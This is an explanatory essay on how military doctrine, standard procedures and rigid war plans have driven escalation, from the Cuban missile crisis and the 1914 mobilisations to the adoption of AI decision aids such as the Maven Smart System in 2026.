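# How military doctrine and routines drive escalation, and how AI could change them

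## Doctrine, procedures, escalation and military AI: the terms

Armed forces turn political decisions into action through doctrine, war plans, written procedures and habits. Historians and political scientists have long studied how these can push a crisis or a war further than any leader intended. The subject now includes the effects of artificial intelligence (AI), which is spreading through military headquarters.

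In a hypothetical case, a president responds to an incident at sea by telling the defence minister to "show firmness", and the minister raises the alert level by one step. Each alert level is a grade of readiness that triggers a preset list of actions across a force: crews return from leave, bombers move to outlying airfields, and warships put to sea. The president meant to send a signal, but intelligence officers on the other side see a force getting ready to fight, and their own commanders also have a preset list of actions for raising readiness.

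### From doctrine to habit

Doctrine is an armed force's official teaching on how it should fight and with what means. It limits the force's equipment, training and procedures, because these are chosen for the kind of war the doctrine describes. A standard operating procedure is a written, rehearsed sequence of steps that a unit or staff follows in a given situation, such as when an unknown aircraft approaches a frigate. Procedures in turn limit what a government can achieve through its rules of engagement, the orders that state when, against whom and with what a unit may use force. For example, a rule that calls for warning shots is of little use if the crew has never practised firing them.

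Procedures and rules together shape routines. A routine is any regular pattern of organisational behaviour, whether it is written in a procedure or is only a habit. If the duty officer always phones the neighbouring headquarters before passing on an alarm, that is a routine, even if no manual mentions it. A service culture is a set of beliefs within an army, navy or air force about the right way to fight. Officers who spend twenty years inside the same routines come to share such a culture, and some of them then write the next edition of the doctrine.

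The US air tasking cycle illustrates why a force would bind itself to fixed procedures. The cycle turns a commander's priorities into a day's flying, and without fixed stages and deadlines the many people involved could not work on the same plan at once. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the process stage by stage. One cycle routinely covers hundreds of targets. For each target, planners pick a weapon, then an aircraft that can carry it through the air defences, then a crew, escorts, tankers, radio frequencies and callsigns. The best matches often clash, and the planners have to revise their choices. The process takes 72 hours from the commander's guidance to the start of flying.

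Fixed stages also let a force train a newcomer for one job and place them directly in a team of strangers. Rehearsed steps are quick, which matters when people are tired or frightened. For the most dangerous weapons, codes and two-person checks are meant to prevent one officer's mistake from launching a missile.

The drawback of the 72-hour timeline is its rigidity. The timeline dates from the Vietnam War, and official US publications reaffirmed it in 2018 and 2024. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one of the two CSET authors repeatedly saw General Tommy Franks, who commanded the campaign, frustrated at having to wait three or four days to hit targets his staff already had on file. A few aircraft on call could hit some urgent targets, but not dozens.

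Routines can also prevent war, as the political scientist Jack Levy has pointed out. The term covers procedures that require an officer to confirm a radar contact before reporting an attack, as well as procedures for launching bombers.

### Kinds of escalation

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. A state can therefore escalate without realizing it if only its opponent sees the increase as significant. HCSS, a research institute in The Hague, calls a rise in the intensity of fighting "vertical" escalation and a spread to other places, times or domains "horizontal" escalation.

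Analysts also classify escalation by its cause. *Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan, Mueller and colleagues, 2008), a RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force, uses three mechanisms, which the summary in Small Wars Journal (2008) lists as deliberate, accidental and inadvertent. The definitions below are standard, and the examples are invented.

- **Deliberate escalation** comes from an act whose author means to raise the intensity or scope of the conflict. *A government bombs an airfield to show that it will go further than its enemy.*
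- **Inadvertent escalation** comes from an intended act whose actor did not expect the other side to see it as crossing a line. *A navy hunts submarines to protect its convoys, and the enemy concludes that it is after the boats that carry nuclear missiles.*
- **Accidental escalation** comes from an act that nobody in authority intended, such as a malfunction or an unauthorised shot. *A faulty launcher fires a missile across the border during maintenance.*

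By these definitions, most escalation that results from routine is inadvertent. In the invented crisis, an officer deliberately ordered the bombers to move, choosing the action from an approved list, and nobody had asked how it would look to the other side. That makes the escalation inadvertent rather than accidental, though the president might well call it an accident.

Automation makes it harder to tell inadvertent escalation from accidental escalation. Suppose a ship's defences, in automatic mode, shoot down a reconnaissance drone that came closer than a preset distance. If the captain chose the distance and switched the mode on, the shot was intended and any escalation is inadvertent. If a software fault made the radar misjudge the distance, the escalation is accidental. The difference matters for the remedy, because better testing will find the fault but won't stop a system that works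 as designed from provoking the other side.

Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis gains by striking or escalating first. In a tightly coupled system, steps depend on each other so closely that a change or error in one immediately spreads to the rest. An alert list is tightly coupled if a single order moves bombers, ships and radars before anyone can cancel part of it.

### Decision aids and automated responses

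An AI decision aid is software that uses machine learning to sort data, assess a situation or propose options, while a person makes the decision. An automated response is a military action that a system starts by itself once preset conditions are met. The distinction depends on whether a person or the system starts the action, not on how advanced the software is. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that Patriot and Aegis, American air-defence systems of the 1980s, could already engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators had activated that mode. Both systems did this with expert systems, which follow rules that people wrote in advance.

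Software that only advises is older still. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces military decision support back to the 1970s, when it ran on intricate decision trees. An engineer can, at least in principle, find the branch of the tree that produced a given piece of advice. Developers train a learned model on large amounts of data instead, and nobody writes its rules down. Such a model may recognise a half-hidden tank that no rule-writer thought to describe, but it is also prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from its training data, as CSET warns in its guidance for commanders. Wood and colleagues argue that criticism of one kind of military AI often does not apply to another, and that people should name the system they mean. That advice is useful here because an image classifier, a chatbot that drafts plans and a missile battery in automatic mode can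 each contribute to escalation in a different way.

Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, distinguishes between a human "in", "on" and "near" the loop. In the loop, a person decides before anything happens, as with a decision aid. On the loop, the machine takes the initiative while a person supervises and can step in. Near the loop, a person shapes the framing, the thresholds and the intent. Annett wants authority to shift between these arrangements as tempo, uncertainty and the risk of escalation change. But a fast crisis is likely to be risky too, and then there is reason both to let the machine act quickly and to make it wait for a person.

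In a headquarters, the two kinds of system come in at different points of the work:

| Stage | AI decision aid | Automated response |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Watches sensor feeds and notifies staff when something matches a condition they have set | Rare; a notification is not yet a military action |
| Intelligence | Labels vehicles and buildings in images, summarises reports | None |
| Planning | Drafts courses of action, the worked-out options that a staff puts before a commander | None |
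| Targeting | Ranks the aircraft or guns that could strike a target | None before approval; software may then pass on the fire order |
| Engagement | Advises a crew on which threat to take first | Air defence in automatic mode; weapons that complete an attack after losing contact with their operator |

The categories start to overlap in the targeting row. The best-known American decision aid is the Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how a user can work on one screen to pick a target that the software has detected, compare the available strike assets by time, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result. For artillery strikes, Maven sends the target data and fire orders to the guns after a person has approved. Cameron Stanley, the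 Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that staff used to do this work across eight or nine systems and moved detections between them by hand.

Maven remains a decision aid because a person still makes the decision, but the steps around that decision have become more tightly coupled. Moving data by hand was slow and introduced errors, but it also meant that another person saw the target. With fewer people seeing each target, more depends on the person who approves it and on that person's resistance to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what it has not flagged.

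*How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a report by the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council, concludes that military AI creates no fundamentally new kind of vulnerability and that escalation will still depend on physical damage and casualties. But AI's speed and opacity leave more room for misperception, and in a complex system it may be hard to tell enemy interference from an ordinary failure. These are informed judgements based on interviews, a workshop and scenarios, not measurements.

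### Adoption in 2026

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War (the new name for the Secretary of Defense), signed the AI Acceleration Strategy. The memorandum (Department of War, 2026) sets up seven projects. One, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and asks his officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

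In the memorandum's most important passage for a study of routines, Hegseth writes that adding AI to existing workflows is not enough, and that the department must re-invent its processes, tactics and procedures as if current AI had existed when people first designed them. Combined with the 30-day target, this means that a staff could rehearse a procedure in spring and be running it on a different model by summer. However, the memorandum is evidence only of what Hegseth wants.

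Maven's growth is better evidence of what units do. The XVIII Airborne Corps first tried the system in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well. By May 2025 Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and at over 100,000 that September. In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to every command, including the reserves. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marines had by then replaced their manual process for filing situation reports, one of the most ordinary military routines, with a Maven application.

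Much of that growth came with the war against Iran. Operation Epic Fury, the US air and missile campaign, began on 28 February 2026. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), senior officials told reporters that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, by Stanley's count, 13,000 in 38 days. It is hard to say how much Maven contributed to this pace. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor (2026) on Maven's performance. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* reports that usage peaked at roughly 20 billion tokens (the small units of text that language models process) in a day, but the Pentagon would not give specific examples of what the activity produced.

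NATO has its own Maven, which reached initial operating capability in 2026 and is open to everyone in Allied Command Operations. In *Melting the frozen middle*, Colonel Arnel David, who runs the project, told Forces News that generals and admirals support it but that his own peers resist it and would rather "stick with the PowerPoint". Adoption is uneven among the European members, according to *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the Estonian think tank ICDS. There is less public evidence on China. CSET examined thousands of requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army published in 2023 and 2024, covering AI for command, intelligence, targeting and other uses. These documents show what the Chinese military wanted to buy, which may be very different from what its units now use.

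Accounts of Maven often cite the same staffing comparison. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that 20 people in the XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work in 2022 that had required 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. The comparison comes from an earlier analysis by CSET and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. CSIS quotes an assessment with the same figures but dates them to exercises in 2023 and 2024. That assessment claims that roughly 20 people in the corps matched the performance of the 2003 cell of more than 2,000 for time-critical targets.

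So the figure compares staff sizes at a similar level of performance, but one staff was in an exercise and the 2003 cell was fighting a real war. Computers and networks also improved in other ways over the nearly twenty years between the two, and the comparison can't separate the effect of those improvements from that of AI. Joe O'Callaghan, the retired colonel who led Maven's development at the corps, has claimed a much smaller reduction. According to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, which cites *The Economist*, he said that with Maven a staff a tenth of the usual size could plan a campaign as large as the Iraq War. Both claims could be true, since planning a whole operation is a bigger job than running one targeting cell, but a tenfold reduction is probably the safer estimate for a real campaign.

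The ratio also doesn't measure whether the targets were the right ones. CSIS holds that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without loss of rigour. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that introducing Maven's AI targeting reduced harm or made strikes more accurate. On the first day of the Iran war, a strike killed more than 170 people at a school in Minab, reportedly because the intelligence was out of date. Twenty people with good software will process outdated intelligence as quickly as current intelligence, and there are far fewer people to notice that it is outdated.

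## How standing procedures shape the execution of a leader's order

In the invented crisis, the president asked for firmness, and the military sent bombers to outlying airfields because it had rehearsed doing so. The best-known theory of this gap between what a leader orders and what a government does comes from Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, who published it in 1969 and expanded it in *Essence of Decision* (1971), a book on the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The United States had discovered Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba, and President John F. Kennedy responded with a naval blockade. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, agreed on 28 October to remove the missiles.

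Allison observed that most analysts explain a government's actions as they would a person's, by looking for the goal behind them. He called this approach Model I. In his organisational process model, or Model II, a government is a loose alliance of organisations, and its actions are the output of their routines.

### How an order becomes an output

No single office can follow all of foreign affairs, so a government divides each problem among its organisations. In a missile crisis, one studies reconnaissance photographs, another plans air strikes and another stops ships. Each needs some freedom to do its part, and each approaches that part according to its own priorities. It reinforces those priorities through the people it recruits and promotes.

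An organisation carries out a leader's order with the procedures it already has. Allison used the word "programme" for a cluster of rehearsed procedures that together produce one kind of action, such as attacking an enemy unit or answering a cable from an embassy. The list of programmes is always short. The more people an action involves, the more it depends on rehearsal, and the less anyone can change it during a crisis. Planners also write programmes for a standard scenario, which may not be the most likely one. In the 1960s the US Tactical Air Command designed its aircraft and trained its pilots for combat with enemy aircraft, although limited wars such as Vietnam required support for ground troops.

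Leaders can decide which organisation will carry out which programme and where, and can adjust the details, but they can't use a programme that nobody has trained for. According to Allison, the Russian tsar in 1914 could mobilise his whole army or none of it. The organisations also supply the information leaders use to decide, and they have often begun to act before the question reaches the leader.

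Finally, thousands of people carry out their parts, each following the procedures of their own unit. Their combined actions may produce a result that nobody chose as a whole. Allison concluded from this that forecasters should expect an organisation to do tomorrow roughly what it does today. He allowed for exceptions, such as after a disaster or a long shortage of money.

The theory grew out of bounded rationality, an idea Herbert Simon and James March developed in the 1940s and 1950s. People have limited attention, so they search until they find an option that is good enough rather than comparing every option. According to Allison, organisations search similarly. They look first near the symptom, then near the solution they already use, and they stop when the discomfort has gone. If they have a routine for the problem, they don't need to search at all.

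### What happened in October 1962

On 4 October 1962 US intelligence officials decided to send a U-2 spy plane over western Cuba. It flew on 14 October and photographed the missile sites. Allison blamed the ten-day delay on a dispute over who should run the flight. The Defense Department wanted an Air Force pilot in case the plane was shot down, while the CIA considered such flights its job and had U-2s that were better at avoiding Soviet missiles. The State Department pressed for something less risky, such as drones. Air Force pilots eventually learned to fly the CIA's U-2s.

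The air strike is a stronger example. Most of Kennedy's advisers at first wanted a "surgical" strike that would destroy the missiles and little else. Air Force planners worked out the details, starting from an existing plan for a massive attack on Cuba. They proposed at least 500 sorties against missile sites, storage depots, airfields and, for the Navy's sake, the artillery facing the US naval base at Guantánamo. The numbers bewildered the advisers. On 21 October Kennedy asked again about a surgical strike, and General Walter Sweeney, head of the Tactical Air Command, replied that he could guarantee no more than 90 per cent success.

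In Allison's account, the surgical strike had been ruled out partly because American manuals listed this type of missile as "mobile", so planners assumed they would have to bomb widely to be sure of hitting it. In the second week of the crisis, analysts found that moving a missile and setting it up again took six days. They changed the label to "movable", and the surgical strike became an option again.

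Allison called General Sweeney's estimate false, but later evidence gives it some support. The Soviet Union had 42 medium-range missiles in Cuba, and American photography located only 33 during the crisis, so a strike planned from the photographs could have missed several. A word in a manual helped keep an option off the president's list for about a week, but that option was probably worse than Allison believed.

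His account of the blockade has held up less well. In it, Kennedy wanted to give Khrushchev time to think, but the Navy had a detailed plan for intercepting ships and wanted to carry it out without interference. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, went to the Navy's operations room and asked Admiral George Anderson what he would do if a Soviet captain refused to answer questions about his cargo. Anderson waved the manual of naval regulations at him and shouted that it was all in there. The story comes from a journalist's 1966 book.

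Allison also suspected the Navy of disobedience. According to published accounts, Kennedy moved the blockade line closer to Cuba on the British ambassador's advice and over the Navy's protests. Allison compared the reported times and positions of the first boarding and concluded that the destroyers had stayed on their original arc, 500 miles from Cuba's eastern tip. He admitted that this was partly speculation, and historians who later examined the Navy's records found no such disobedience.

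Allison also described Soviet cargo ships stopping short of the quarantine line on the morning of 24 October, but the ships carrying missiles had turned back the day before, when they were still hundreds of miles away. He wrote that Kennedy had ordered American Jupiter missiles out of Turkey and Italy before the crisis, which would mean they were still there in October because his order had been ignored. But in the best-known document on the matter, a memorandum of August 1962, the White House only asked what action could get the missiles out of Turkey.

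There is little evidence that anyone openly defied Kennedy during the Cuban Missile Crisis. The more dangerous moments, such as the encounters with Soviet submarines and aircraft, came when crews followed their standing orders.

Moscow shipped the missiles to Cuba in secret, but the crews laid out the launch sites in the same pattern as at home, which American photo interpreters knew. This makes little sense as a plan for hiding missiles, but more sense if the crews were following their usual routine. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, count this among Allison's interesting insights, but add that the Soviets may have had sound engineering reasons for the layout.

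### Do simple routines produce simple behaviour?

Bendor and Hammond mostly examine the logic of Allison's models rather than the history. They find it hard to tell what Model II assumes. On one reading, all the organisations want the same thing and merely lack time and information. But Allison also describes agencies that fight over areas of responsibility and offer a leader one real option between two extremes, which implies that their goals conflict. The 500-sortie plan fits either reading. The planners may have reached for the old plan in good faith, in which case Kennedy only had to explain more clearly what he wanted. Or the Air Force may have preferred a large strike to a small one, and explaining would not have helped.

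Another criticism is that many of Allison's hypotheses are only loosely connected to his assumptions, so if a hypothesis turns out to be wrong, it is unclear whether the theory is wrong too.

Bendor and Hammond also argue that some of Model II's central claims fail on logical grounds. Allison moves from simple rules to simple, predictable behaviour, and they give six ways in which this can go wrong:

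- **Varied inputs.** A disaster-relief agency can work entirely by the book, and still nobody can say what it will be doing next month, because nobody knows where the next flood will be.
- **Rules that feed on their own results.** Suppose an agency sets next year's figure, x, by a fixed formula from this year's: 3.7 × x × (1 − x). If it starts at 0.40, the tenth result is 0.53. If it starts at 0.41, the tenth result is 0.83. The rule contains no chance at all, but its results look random.
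- **Learning from experience.** An official has two methods, which succeed 80 and 60 per cent of the time, and leans towards a method after each success and away from it after each failure. By Bendor and Hammond's formula, the official will use the better method only two-thirds of the time in the long run and will never settle on either.
- **Combination.** Chess has six kinds of piece, each with a few legal moves, and players will never exhaust the possible games.
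- **Rules that generate rules.** If a defence ministry always spends a tenth of its budget on research, the result is a stream of new weapons, each with its own procedures.
- **Very large sets of rules.** Two rules may apply to the same case. A lawyer can know the whole law and still not know which precedent the judge will pick.

Bendor and Hammond argue about what is possible and don't claim that any particular agency uses these rules. But Allison's rule that tomorrow will look like today is least reliable in a crisis, when people most need a forecast, because that is when a force's inputs vary most and it combines its procedures in ways nobody has tried.

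The idea that standing procedures give a leader a menu of options still holds. Chess works in a similar way, since a player can reach an enormous number of positions but can never move a bishop straight up the board. During the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy could combine ships, aircraft and messages in many ways, but on any given morning he could use units only for things they already knew how to do. An opponent with a copy of the American manuals would have recognised most of the single moves, but could still have mistaken an unplanned combination of them for a plan.

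Allison's other weak inference is that because people are limited, organisations must be equally limited. An organisation can split a problem among specialists who work at the same time, and it can guard against failure by duplicating work. When the US Navy developed the Polaris missile, it set several teams to work independently on the same key component. If each of three such teams has a 50 per cent chance of finishing on time, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent.

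Simon valued routines because they free attention for whatever is new in a situation. Bendor and Hammond trace his disagreement with Allison to their different standards of comparison. Simon compared an organisation with a single person working alone, while Allison in effect compared it with a perfectly rational leader. Bendor and Hammond ask how well the United States could have run the blockade if it had needed to invent every procedure on the spot. Allison's cases show the problems routines caused Kennedy, but routines also made the blockade available to him as an option.

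### Does a new tool replace a routine?

A headquarters that adopts an AI decision aid already has plans, manuals and rehearsed procedures. The aid could replace these, or the staff could fit it into them. A theory by the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay helps to judge which is more likely.

*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as recognising a tank in a blurred photograph. Judgment means deciding which outcomes are worth having and what to give up for them. A forecast can give the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much a person minds getting wet. Machine learning makes prediction easier, which raises the value of good data and human judgment. In war both are often scarce. *Prediction and Judgment*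 (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022), the full version of the argument, therefore concludes that reliance on AI will make people more important in war. It calls the overall effect on decision-making "indeterminate", in a passage reprinted by the trade site OODA Loop.

In their 2020 paper they sort military tasks by these two conditions:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear judgment** | Machines have the advantage: logistics, administration | Automation is risky: targeting errors |
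| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together: intelligence, planning | People have the advantage: strategy, command |

People can sometimes decide in advance exactly which conditions call for which action. One decision then covers many cases, and authority tends to move to the top of the organisation. When cases differ too much for this, someone has to decide what to do after each prediction, and authority spreads down to junior staff.

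A judgment settled in advance is very close to a standard operating procedure, so a leader who relies on it has the same problem McNamara had with the Navy's manual. The system will do what somebody decided months ago for an imagined situation. A leader can therefore control the rule centrally without controlling what happens on the day.

*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) explains why military routines are likely to absorb AI. It argues that the potential for automating a military task depends on how far the organisation has already standardised it. Doctrine breaks a complicated operation into steps, scripts and templates, and this regularity produces the data that a machine needs. The most bureaucratic parts of a force are therefore the best candidates for automation. Early experience with the Maven Smart System fits this argument, as the Marines moved their situation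 reports into a Maven application but still file them. Targeting also fits, despite its violence, because few military tasks have such a fixed sequence of stages.

If the Air Force planners of 1962 had had a modern planning tool, it would have drawn on the existing attack plan and on manuals that called the missiles mobile. It would probably have produced the 500-sortie strike in minutes. That speed could have helped, because Kennedy could have asked for ten smaller versions the same afternoon. But someone would still have had to question whether the missiles were mobile, and people using a tool that takes its data from the manuals have no particular reason to question that.

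A new tool can change a routine even when it is absorbed into it. Lindsay's book *Information Technology and Military Power* (2020), as Goldfarb and Lindsay summarise it, describes how systems meant to reduce uncertainty create more of it, while staff struggle to connect them, negotiate access to data and repair faulty settings. In *The More Dismal Science*, Lindsay (2024) expects AI to amplify coordination problems in the same way. If he is right, each new tool adds rules and connections to a headquarters that already has many, and by Bendor and Hammond's reasoning its output becomes harder to predict even when the leader's options stay the same.

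Much of this repair work takes time that a crisis may not allow. Lindsay cites David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from an advisory panel on President Reagan's missile-defence programme. Parnas pointed out that military software becomes reliable only after people have corrected it in use. For example, programmers flew to Navy ships by helicopter, and computer trucks in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. A missile-defence system would have to fight its whole war in 30 to 90 minutes, with no chance to correct its software.

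The theory has weaknesses. It comes from the economics of commercial firms, and neither author compared a headquarters' decisions before and after it adopted AI. Prediction and judgment have also become harder to separate. A language model that drafts three courses of action influences which options the commander considers, because it leaves out all the others. In 2023 Lindsay advised readers to prepare for disappointment with military AI. Armed forces adopted Maven quickly, without waiting to see whether he was right, but the number of users doesn't prove him wrong about performance.

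Hegseth's plan to redesign the Pentagon's procedures around AI would replace existing routines. Lindsay's account suggests that this is harder than adding AI to them. Even in business, he writes, only a handful of industries, most notably online advertising, have rebuilt their processes around automated prediction, and most firms have put the new tool into the old process. If the Pentagon succeeds, a president will have different options but still a limited set of them, because units will have to rehearse the new procedures like the old ones. For the first few years, the president's advisers will also have less experience of what a given order sets in motion.

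## War plans that are hard to change or stop

The outbreak of war in 1914 is the standard case of war plans moving faster than diplomacy. On 29 July, Tsar Nicholas II of Russia ordered a partial mobilisation, but about a day later his ministers and generals persuaded him to order a full one. Allison's claim that the tsar could mobilise his whole army or none of it is therefore not quite accurate, though whether he had a workable middle option has long been debated.

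To mobilise, an army called its reservists to their depots, equipped them and sent them by rail to the frontier. The continental powers kept only part of their armies on active duty in peacetime, so they could not fight a large war without mobilising.

### The mobilisations of July and August 1914

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia, and Germany backed Austria-Hungary. Russia supported Serbia, and France was Russia's ally. Nearly four weeks passed before any country mobilised, but the steps that followed took less than two weeks.

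| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 23 July | Austria-Hungary gives Serbia 48 hours to accept its demands |
| 24–25 July | Russia's government decides to support Serbia and to begin secret preparations short of mobilisation |
| 25 July | Serbia mobilises; Austria-Hungary orders a partial mobilisation against it |
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia |
| 29 July | The tsar approves general mobilisation, cancels it that evening and allows only a partial one, against Austria-Hungary |
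| 30 July | The tsar orders general mobilisation after all |
| 31 July | Austria-Hungary orders general mobilisation; Germany gives Russia twelve hours to stop |
| 1 August | France and Germany order general mobilisation on the same afternoon; Germany declares war on Russia |
| 3 August | Germany declares war on France |
| 4 August | Germany invades Belgium; Britain declares war on Germany |

Germany had the most reason to hurry. Russia needed about 40 days to mobilise fully, while Germany and France needed about two weeks. Germany planned to use that gap of nearly four weeks to send most of its army west and beat France, then bring it back by rail to meet the Russians. Every day of Russian preparation that Germany did not match shortened the gap.

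The plan dated back to a December 1905 memorandum by Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the General Staff, who wanted to get around the French fortresses by marching through Belgium and a corner of the Netherlands. His successor, Helmuth von Moltke, left the Netherlands out. According to 1914-1918-online's *Pre-war Military Planning* (2019), Moltke wanted neutral Dutch ports as a "windpipe" through which Germany could import goods in a long war. But avoiding Dutch territory squeezed the German right wing into a narrow strip south of the border. The plan routed four armies of over 840,000 men through Aachen, and the railway from there into Belgium ran through Liège, a city ringed by twelve forts.

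Germany therefore had to seize Liège in the first days, before the Belgians could prepare its defence or destroy the bridges and tunnels. There was no time to wait for the reservists, so units near the border began the attack on the night of 5 August, four days after the mobilisation order.

Germany's war plan coupled mobilisation and attack very tightly. The order that called up reservists also started an invasion of neutral Belgium within the week. Russia could in principle mobilise and keep its armies waiting behind the frontier, but Germany could not do that without giving up its plan. Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the chancellor and head of the civilian government, apparently learned of the planned attack on Liège only on 31 July.

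### Why partial mobilisation and late changes looked impossible

The Russian government first wanted to mobilise only against Austria-Hungary, as a warning that would not threaten Germany. Its General Staff had no detailed schedule for this. The Warsaw military district bordered both enemies, so leaving it out was unsafe and including it would alarm Germany. The general mobilisation schedule also drew reservists and railway wagons from all over the empire. A partial mobilisation would put men and wagons in the wrong places for that schedule, and if Germany then entered the war, the full mobilisation would start in disorder.

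The generals saw this as a reason to skip the partial step. The Russian foreign ministry's diary records that General Nikolai Yanushkevich, the chief of staff, promised to smash his telephone once he had the tsar's consent, so that nobody could reach him with another cancellation.

Moltke faced a similar request on 1 August. The German ambassador in London telegraphed that Britain might keep France out of the war, and Kaiser Wilhelm II told Moltke to send the whole army east. Moltke answered that this was impossible and that the attempt would produce a disorderly crowd of armed men without supplies. His staff had stopped preparing a full eastern deployment in 1913. Wilhelm halted the advance into Luxembourg that evening, although one detachment had already crossed the border. He let the advance resume a few hours later, when a message from London showed that the ambassador had misunderstood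 the offer.

According to Barbara Tuchman's popular history *The Guns of August* (1962), Moltke's railway planners had to schedule 140 trains for a single German army corps and as many again for its supplies. At one train every ten minutes, the corps would take more than 23 hours to pass a given station, even without its supplies. Moving the corps to another line would take that time away from every corps already scheduled there.

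Tuchman also writes that General von Staab, who ran the railway section, took Moltke's answer as an insult to his office. Staab later published a book of charts to show that, with notice on 1 August, he could have had four of the seven German armies in the east by 15 August. He had a reputation to defend, and nobody can test his claim now. But if he was even roughly right, Moltke's real difficulty was the lack of a finished timetable.

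### How much did the plans cause?

Jack Levy argues in his 1986 article *Organizational Routines and the Causes of War* that routines never cause a war on their own. A mobilisation schedule has no effect until a government is in a dispute it is willing to mobilise over. Levy (2021) lists at least a dozen other causes that scholars have proposed for the First World War, including alliances, arms races, the press and concern for status.

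Levy's other main point in 1986 is that the more a plan reflects real military necessity, the less the plan itself counts as a cause. If any competent staff would have written the same timetable, the cause is the geography, railways and alliances that forced it on them. A plan is a cause in its own right only to the extent that planners could have written a different one and did not, whether from habit, preference or neglect.

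This test gives different results for different parts of the 1914 plans. Russia's 40 days came mostly from distance and thin railways, and better planning could not have reduced them to fourteen. The staff was more clearly responsible for the lack of a partial mobilisation schedule, since the government had considered a partial mobilisation during the Balkan crisis of November 1912. The dash for Liège followed from Moltke's choice not to invade the Netherlands, for which he had a good economic reason. The decision to stop preparing an eastern deployment was also a choice.

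Schlieffen's plan had also lost part of its justification. He wrote his memorandum just after Japan defeated Russia, when Germany could send almost all its forces against France with little fear of an attack from the east. Documents that became available in the 1990s suggest that he was seizing an unexpected opportunity rather than completing fifteen years of thought (1914-1918-online). By 1914 the Russian army had recovered. Moltke also expected a long war, but he kept a plan meant for a short one. A plausible reason, according to the same entry, is that it was the best plan available and would capture some of the richest industrial regions of France and Belgium even if it failed. Beliefs mattered too, especially the widespread faith in attack that Van Evera (1984) describes in *Cult of the Offensive*.

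Levy adds that good routines can deter war and reduce confusion. An army that can mobilise reliably in two weeks is a less tempting target than one that can't, and a staff that knows its schedule is less likely to act out of panic. A government worried about lock-in therefore shouldn't simply throw out its plans. The tsar would have been weaker without a schedule, and no better informed.

### Trachtenberg's objection

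Tuchman wrote that the leaders tried to back away from war "but the pull of military schedules dragged them forward". The historian Marc Trachtenberg disagrees. He sets out his view in the main essay of the forum *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), where he and the other contributors debate it.

Trachtenberg argues that leaders on both sides understood the risks they were taking. The Russians hoped to keep the preparations of 24 and 25 July secret, which they would have had no reason to do if they had thought them harmless. A Russian document of November 1912 had even recommended "clever diplomatic negotiations" to calm the enemy while the army got ready. German intelligence noticed the preparations anyway, and on 28 July Moltke warned that Germany's military position was getting worse from day to day. So the German generals were reacting to real Russian measures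 when they pressed for action.

He also doubts that the mobilisation schedules cut short much diplomacy. No government had seriously considered terms that would satisfy Austria-Hungary and still leave Serbia independent. The military measures themselves prompted the late rush to negotiate. Bethmann had assumed that Russia was bluffing. He learned of its partial mobilisation on 29 July, and at three o'clock the next morning he demanded that Austria-Hungary accept a negotiated settlement. Trachtenberg therefore sees little sense in treating mobilisation as an outside force that interrupted the talks, since there might have been no talks without it.

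One reply to Trachtenberg is that mobilisation may have made the leaders bargain, but it left them almost no time to do so. He concedes it is largely correct that Russia's general mobilisation kept the negotiations from running their course. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, made his most useful offer on 31 July, when he said Britain would leave France and Russia to the consequences if they rejected a reasonable German proposal. The historian Luigi Albertini, whom Trachtenberg quotes, thought Grey had probably not even drafted the telegram when Berlin learned of the Russian mobilisation. That news came less than a day and a half after Bethmann's demand to Vienna.

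Levy takes a position between Tuchman's and Trachtenberg's. He thinks the alliances, the leaders' interests and their troubles at home already made war likely when the archduke died. The leaders had some choices, but fewer as the crisis went on. That fits the German case well, since Bethmann could still change his policy on 29 July but could change little by the evening of 31 July.

Dale Copeland's reply in the same forum is more critical of both sides. He holds that Germany preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia because it wanted to fight before Russia grew too strong. If so, the exact order of the mobilisations matters little, and better timetables would not have prevented the war. Jarausch (1969), in *The Illusion of Limited War*, judges Bethmann less harshly, arguing that he took a "calculated risk" on a local Balkan war and failed partly because Russia mobilised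 fully.

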